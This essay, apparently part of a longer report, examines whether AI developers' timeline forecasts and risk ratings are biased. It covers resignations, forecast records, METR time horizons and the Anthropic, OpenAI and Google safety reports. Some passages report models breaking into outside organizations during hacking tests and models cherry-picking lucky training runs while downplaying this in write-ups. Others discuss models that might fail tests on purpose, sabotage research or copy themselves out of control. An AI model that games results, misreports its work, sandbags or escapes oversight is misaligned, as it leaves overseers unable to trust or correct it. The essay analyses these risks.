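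Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best-known recent case. Coxon wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. By resigning, Coxon therefore gave up the whole stake and any gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Coxon also told Axios that they feared what racing would lead to, but that they had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Someone trying to damage the company as much as possible would probably have left that out.

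Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, a previous employer, and could profit if frightening talk does raise the value of AI companies. But Coxon accused OpenAI as well, and called for a pause that would hurt it. Attention is a more plausible reward, since the announcement drew more than 115 million views within a day or so.

Even a sincere resignation shows only what one person believes. AI developers employ thousands of people, and the few who resign in protest will be among the most frightened. If risk estimates within a company range from 1 to 30 percent, the public will mostly hear from people whose estimates are near 30 percent.

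Coxon's claim about other people may be more informative. In the same announcement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press and voice fear in private. If so, the companies' public warnings are too mild, the reverse of what the marketing theory predicts. Coxon's claim is hearsay, like the pension industry's account of a second, lower assumed return. But Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), backed Coxon up, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

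A cynic could still call that number advertising, because it makes the technology sound powerful. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* presents it alongside Hubinger's other remark, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That remark is harder to call advertising, because it makes Anthropic sound unprepared, which damages a company that sells itself on safety.

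People don't always leave AI developers in protest. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2026 after the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Heidecke may have objected to the merger or just lost a job because of it, and an outsider can't infer a risk estimate from either explanation.

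Developers who call for a slowdown usually sacrifice less than they seem to. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments and developers build a way to slow down together and verify that rivals had stopped. It argued that without coordination, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic gives up nothing by making this offer until others accept it. A company would say the same thing if it sincerely feared a race, but also if it was near the front and wanted everyone to stop where they were.

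In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI if it starts to advance beyond human control. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped to shape the letter. OpenAI's employees therefore needed little courage to sign it, since their boss approved.

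An actual pause is better evidence than a proposed one. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in July that they had halted development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. These pauses deserve more weight the longer they lasted and the more the companies gave up. Losing six months of training would be a serious sacrifice, unlike spending a week on repairs, which is ordinary engineering.

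A company's reports of its own failures deserve weight for similar reasons. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests of their hacking skills, which showed poor control over its experiments. But Anthropic found the incidents in a review that followed a similar episode at OpenAI, so it may have expected the news to come out anyway and preferred to announce it first. The break-ins also demonstrated the models' skill, which customers might admire. Admissions are therefore most credible when they make a company look careless without making its product look strong, as with a monitoring system that never worked or a test that measured the wrong thing.

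### One company, two audiences

A more direct way to look for slant is to compare what one company tells different audiences about the same thing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, for example, found that AI had produced "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

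Both statements could be true, for several reasons.

The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to cover AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Sekhon, DeepMind's strategist, had used a stricter meaning in the summer, when he saw only "precursors" in current practice and remarked that engineers had used steam engines to build the next steam engine. Google already has recursive self-improvement under the loose definition but not the strict one.

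Speeding up one step may also do little to shorten the whole project. Suppose a new model takes ten months, two of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the project still takes 8.4 months. AI wrote more than three-quarters of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, so AI may save less time than its share of the code suggests.

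AI could be essential to progress without accelerating it. If each new model takes 20 percent more work than the last, and AI makes researchers 20 percent more productive, the pace stays the same, but it would slow without AI. An engineer who calls AI's help a major factor and a safety team that reports no acceleration could therefore both be telling the truth.

Finally, the statements cover different periods and perhaps different outcomes. Google released more Gemini 4 models after the first one, Argon, and AI may have contributed more to the later ones. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule, which doesn't require faster progress. A company can, for instance, split one large advance into several products.

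Still, each audience received the version that suited Google. The October finding is in the part of the report on the risk of losing control of AI, where a large acceleration would be a warning sign. The interview reached customers and investors, who want to hear that $205 billion of spending is producing something. Self-interest would produce this pattern, but this is a single comparison between two statements that different people made for different purposes. A better test would compare answers to the same question, such as how many more months Gemini 4 would have taken without any help from AI. Outsiders can't work that out themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

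The table gives the likely direction of bias for each kind of estimate and audience. For a timeline, a high number means a late date.

| Estimate | Audience | Gain from a high number | Gain from a low number | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Investors and recruits | Less embarrassment if progress is slow | Justifies spending and joining now | Too early |
| Timeline | Lawmakers | Weakens the case for urgent rules | Attention and a say in the rules | Unclear |
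| Current speed-up from AI | Investors and customers | Suggests the spending is working | Little | Too high |
| Current speed-up from AI | Readers of safety reports | Little | Supports release without new limits | Too low |
| Risk from a model on sale | Customers and regulators | A reputation for power or candor | Permits release and reassures buyers | Too low |
| Risk from future AI | The public and lawmakers | Makes the product seem powerful and supports rules that burden smaller rivals | Less pressure for strict regulation | Unclear |
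| Risk from rivals' open models | Lawmakers | Restrictions on competitors | Little for a seller of closed models | Too high |

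## How have AI developers' timeline forecasts turned out?

A developer that is raising money or hiring gains more from forecasting an early date than a late one, so the forecasts whose deadlines have passed should mostly have proved too early. Few deadlines have passed so far. The table covers forecasts with deadlines in 2025 and 2026, as they stood in early December 2026. Most of the wording comes from a yearly collection of AI predictions compiled by the blogger jessicata, who also graded those about 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, quotes Amodei's remarks about code more fully and gives his own verdict on the 90 percent forecast.

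| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false | jessicata |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False, but disputed | jessicata and Greenblatt |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months, AI "may" write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Unclear | No one formally |
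| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Depends on the tasks | No one formally |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated research intern" | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Exceeded in mathematics | Outside mathematicians |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met by early December | No one formally |

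None of these forecasts came with a numerical probability. Musk's were the most clearly wrong. In 2025 he postponed the date by up to a year and predicted a more capable system, one "smarter than any human at anything". Such a system could easily do office work, but when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

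Amodei's forecast about code is harder to grade because he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. jessicata called it false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines, since a simple script can produce any number of them. A reader objected that lines are a natural measure of the amount of code. Greenblatt also thought the forecast had failed, but called the situation somewhat complicated. More than a year after the deadline, Google said only that AI wrote over three-quarters of its AI lab's production code.

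Outsiders would have learned little from even a correct forecast of how much code AI would write. Greenblatt notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic's employees said AI made them only 20 to 40 percent faster, although it probably wrote most of the code they kept. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it for less valuable purposes. For this reason, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues that Anthropic's later jump in code output overstates how much faster its research became. Some of his colleagues disagree.

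### Grading one's own intern

OpenAI declared its research intern finished on September 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it and measured its own progress.

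The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Suppose agents finish one in five three-day tasks, and a researcher has to step in twice along the way. That could count as an intern, though few managers would accept the same performance from a human one. OpenAI's own data show that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

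The announcement also reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions that this figure shows how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's date for the intern was as much a goal as a forecast. When the company announced its dates, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called them internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A company can move staff and computing power toward its own goal, so meeting that goal on time is weaker evidence of foresight than correctly forecasting someone else's work.

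OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too cautious. In 2025 it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The overly cautious forecast suggests that OpenAI doesn't always shade its dates early to please investors.

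### Which forecasts get collected

In a wider collection, jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025 from developers and others. Eight expected too much of AI, and only one, jessicata's own, expected too little. But jessicata calls this a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Predictions that little will change are less likely to be collected.

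The record also makes forecasters look too optimistic because the earliest predicted dates come due first. Suppose ten people forecast the same breakthrough, one for each year from 2026 to 2035, and it arrives in 2031. Their average forecast, 2030.5, is about right. But by the end of 2028 three forecasts will have come due, all of them too early, so an observer might conclude that the whole group was far too optimistic.

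Grading a forecast as true or false also doesn't show how far off it was. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems. That didn't happen, but AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, eleven months after the deadline.

It is too early to tell whether the forecasts that matter most to investors and governments are right. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though developers' definitions vary.

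| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 |
| Amodei, 2025 | "quite likely" to have AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in 2–3 years | 2028 |
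| Sam Altman (OpenAI), 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | A demanding form of AGI is "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2030 |

Google DeepMind's forecast dates for AGI haven't moved later, though critics often joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which is no later than the original range. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported a higher probability than Legg had given in 2025, though for a milestone that may be easier to reach.

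### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic's forecast has the nearest deadline, and Greenblatt examined it in detail in late 2025. Anthropic made the forecast in recommendations to the White House, where it described "powerful AI" as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of the AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

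To make this testable, Greenblatt translated it into three abilities:

- advancing AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- doing virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company in most fields;
- doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call the forecast false if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. One of jessicata's readers interpreted it more modestly, arguing that it covers only tasks a Nobel laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas Nobel-winning discoveries take years. On that reading, Anthropic could claim success with a much weaker system. One of the examples in Amodei's description, proving unsolved mathematical theorems, has already come true.

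Anthropic's confidence is also unclear. It wrote in a blog post that "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027. But in the submission that the post described, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei wrote in his original essay that they might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic's probability was about 50 percent and put his own at 6 percent. With those numbers, a miss would favor his estimate by a factor of only 1.9 (94 divided by 50), while powerful AI arriving on time would favor Anthropic's by a factor of more than 8. If Anthropic meant 25 percent, a miss would barely distinguish the two estimates, which is why Greenblatt asked the company for predictions about earlier dates that outsiders could check.

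He also knew of nobody at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon, besides Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark. The official forecast may therefore reflect the views of the company's leaders more than those of its researchers.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Greenblatt's main reason for doubt was a trend that METR had found. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon might take only ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

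The length of tasks AI models can complete, known as their time horizon, has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He expected a horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026 based on the long-running trend, or 3 hours if the model had to succeed 80 percent of the time, which is far from enough to replace a company's engineers.

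Progress was faster than the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

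Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend to trust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth took less improvement in AI than the graph suggests.

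METR's tasks also favor work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update that included longer and more open-ended tasks, reports that coding skills kept growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, the researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

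### Milestones on the way to 2027

Anthropic had published no interim forecasts beyond the one about code, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by outside forecasters in which comparable AI appears in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had reached only the scenario's June 2025, so he compressed its remaining 27 months of events into the 17 months left before March 2027.

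| By | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A day's work | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks' work | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months' work | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | (Virtually full automation) |

Greenblatt set these milestones, and Anthropic never endorsed them. If a company expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027, it could miss them all and its forecast could still prove correct. Greenblatt himself forecast that December 2026 would look roughly like the March row.

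OpenAI's figures fall short of even that row. The November installment of *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Greenblatt had expected AI to succeed more than half the time on tasks that take a whole day. Schrittwieser's forecast of full days of autonomous work by mid-2026 therefore looks correct on METR's tests but too early on OpenAI's tasks.

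Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). Greenblatt's example for June was an inference task, writing efficient software to run a large Chinese model on Amazon's chips. He had expected AI on the fast path to usually succeed at it.

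Epoch AI tested whether models can come up with useful new ideas, a skill that neither METR's original tasks nor OpenAI's figures cover well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours on specialized chips and asked each to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15 percent once the testers accounted for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

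Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. An AI company that based its own estimates on such reports would have a new source of self-serving numbers. Two newer models failed to match the human paper fully even though they had probably seen it in training, so carrying out an idea remained difficult too. This is only one task, however, and Owen and Bye say models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

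### Why the measures disagree

In November 2026, two commentators compared AI progress with *AI 2027* and reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged it to be several months ahead, while Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found it far behind.

Naam compared models' success inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons, which he estimated from the models' scores on many other tests. He estimated that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. By his calculation, this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Greenblatt had assumed a ratio of two, though for 50 percent success.

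An 80 percent success rate is hard to reach on real work because some of the tasks people give agents are impossible or too vague to complete. If 15 percent of tasks are like this, an agent must complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks but reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so something other than length seems to cause many of their failures. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because they have clear instructions and a definite right answer.

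OpenAI's measure also has weaknesses. An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, which can hide some of the progress.

Mowshowitz relied on a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company whose forecast is at issue. METR concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. By Mowshowitz's summary, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This supports Anthropic's forecast much more than OpenAI's figures do. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent. If AI accounts for just over half of a doubling, it has already sped up progress by more than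 50 percent, which suggests that Anthropic may be nearer the fast schedule than the slow one.

Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google reported no significant acceleration of its own research in October. The companies may differ in how much their research has accelerated, or they may be measuring different things.

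Self-reports from staff don't settle the matter either. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report that used an employee survey as evidence of how far AI could automate the employees' research (METR, 2026). METR found the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Its earlier research had also shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

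### How outside forecasters did

People with less to gain from an early date have also made large errors, often by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Most forecasts from the institute's newer expert panel are not yet due, such as its forecast that the share of work hours involving AI will rise from 2 to 18 percent by 2030.

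Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are useful because she wrote them down in advance and scored them. In December 2024 she filled in a yearly survey run by the forecasting group Sage. She overestimated 2025 progress on almost every test of AI ability. The main exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from about 2 to 24 percent a week after she answered. She also expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025, multiplied by 12 to give a yearly rate, to be about $17 billion. The survey's figure was $30.5 billion. The survey's low starting figure may explain part of that miss.

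Cotra listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't manage in 2026, and expected to be wrong about one of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture came four months later. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) had counted solutions to 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months, during a wave of AI results. Forecasts about more extreme capabilities have fared better. Cotra gave only a 10 percent chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's October figures suggest that it can't.

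Greenblatt's forecast for METR's tests was also too late. In 2025 he expected horizons to reach two weeks, or 80 working hours, around the start of 2028. Cotra's revised guess was that AI would pass 100 hours one year before that.

OpenAI and the outsiders thus made the same mistake about mathematics. By the stake test, this suggests that they shared a model of AI progress that was wrong about one field, not that anyone's interest biased the forecasts. The outsiders were also too optimistic about the 2025 tests, which shows that forecasters can expect too much without owning shares in an AI company. But none of the outsiders was as confident as Musk that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026.

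Several outsiders have since moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz says METR's study of Anthropic led many people to do so. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated the question on Patel's podcast two weeks later, still gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

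## How do AI developers estimate the risk of their own systems?

Few of AI developers' risk estimates are numbers, and most can never be checked against events, whereas a timeline forecast eventually can be, even if people argue about the outcome. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk that misalignment in its models (acting on goals or reasoning their developers would reject) would cause a catastrophe "very low", and in August it called the risk "low". No later event will show how accurate either estimate was, so an outsider has to look at how the company arrived at them.

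Developers explain their reasoning in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report gives the developer's argument that the dangers are acceptable.

### Eight claims and one word

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Its misalignment section considers eight ways a model could do catastrophic harm, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, or copying itself out of the company's control.

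Anthropic divides the problem into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects much of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

In his claim-by-claim review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can fill in the terms. Anthropic fills them in with phrases, calling unknown, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 percent and the safeguards would work 60 percent of the time. The chance that misalignment exists and gets past them is then 0.4 percent. With 5 percent and 50 percent, which fit the words about as well, the chance is 2.5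 percent, about six times as high.

The terms also depend on each other. Pervasive misalignment could stay unknown only if it got past the company's tests and monitoring, so Mowshowitz doubts that the company would then stop the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its first claim, that its models are bad at acting covertly, supports many of the others. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from tests in which models struggled to reason or act without leaving traces. A model that was good at hiding might recognize such a test and fail it on purpose.

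The eight claims together led Anthropic to an overall risk rating of "very low". It then raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks "low" is right, but notes that one of the claims already rates the risk from deliberate corruption of a model as "low", so the overall rating could hardly have been lower.

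### When models outgrow the tests

Anthropic also assesses the risk that AI will automate research, including AI research. In February 2026 it wanted to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this. The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to rule out that ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the survey worked.

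The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 45 percent or 0.1 percent, so even a unanimous result could not have supported a rating of "very low".

Five of the 16 employees first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify. Four of them then put the chance below 50 percent, and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, since one heading was about capabilities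 "that we don't expect to see".

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research.

METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. Anthropic's current threshold covers this case. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses the threshold when AI abilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

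A numerical threshold is easier to argue about than a phrase, but it is still unclear whether Anthropic has crossed this one. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, includes values well above and below it. In September Anthropic wrote that its new model, Fable 5.1, accelerated research "in line with current trends", which could be true even if the current trend was already twice the old one. Anthropic later wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

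In its November 2026 review of how the August report handled automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A level at OpenAI, a comparison at Google

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions set out by OpenAI:

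- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, reported that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released it the same day, with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

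The Critical level describes what a model can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone, so releasing a model at that level isn't a contradiction. The likelihood of harm depends on whether the protections hold, which requires a separate judgment. The conditions also require judgment, since someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

Google's finding of no significant acceleration, in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, also relied on both measurement and judgment. Google had numbers for some of the inputs, such as the share of code changes that needed human guidance, but someone had to decide how much acceleration would count as significant.

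| Developer and danger | Main evidence | What someone must judge | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misalignment | Tests, monitoring, experience with earlier models | How eight verbal claims add up | "Low" |
| Anthropic: automated research | Test scores, signs of faster progress | How much progress has sped up, and why | "Low", with less confidence than before |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks | Automated tests and other evaluations | Whether the model meets the conditions and the protections are good enough | Critical ability, released with protections |
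| Google: loss of control | AI's share of coding and need for guidance | What counts as significant | "No significant end-to-end acceleration" |

Developers also choose which dangers to assess. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of its core dangers, when OpenAI gave its most serious rating for the risk of cyberattacks.

Test results also depend on how hard the testers push a model. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, testers who allow one attempt will usually conclude that it can't do the task. Testers who allow ten will see it succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. Better tools can make a similar difference, which is one reason METR doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the upper limit of its abilities.

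Developers can change their tests even after a release. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests for Astra on September 22 and added the new results to the system card. Disclosing the change is good practice, but readers comparing scores across models need to check that the scores come from the same version of the test.

### Who can move a threshold

Each company writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It argues for a coordinated slowdown on the grounds that the "least cautious" developers might catch up if others stopped alone, which is also an argument against pausing unilaterally. The argument is serious, but nearly any developer close to the frontier could use it to excuse continuing.

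The change probably had mixed effects on Anthropic's ratings. A company that must stop work if it admits a model is dangerous has a strong reason not to admit it, much as euro governments had a reason to forecast deficits just under 3 percent. Without the commitment, Anthropic has less reason to avoid an honest rating, but a worse rating no longer obliges it to stop.

In July 2026 an outside review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). In November the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI behind a safety-focused brand.

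Some changes improve a threshold. For example, Anthropic's new measure of research speed covers a danger that asking whether AI can replace an entry-level researcher could miss. But Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic's revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons considers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts, leaving out other routes to a weapon.

Anthropic also seems to have narrowed its definition of misalignment risk. Its February assessment listed "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of harm, while the August report, according to Mowshowitz, excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic may have had a good reason to treat accidents separately, but the change would mean that its ratings of "very low" in February and "low" in August don't cover quite the same risks. NASA similarly narrowed its definition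 of engine failure when it stopped counting cracked blades, which made its engine record look better.

Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but he objects to loosening them just as a model is about to cross a threshold.

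### Estimates of different things

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, which CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) also reported, is compatible with Anthropic's "low". Hubinger's figure covers all the AI that anyone might build within a decade, while the company's ratings cover its existing models. Someone can think today's models are fairly safe and still expect much more dangerous ones by 2035. Hubinger also considers current models low-risk, and was one of two internal reviewers of the company's pilot risk report, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible".

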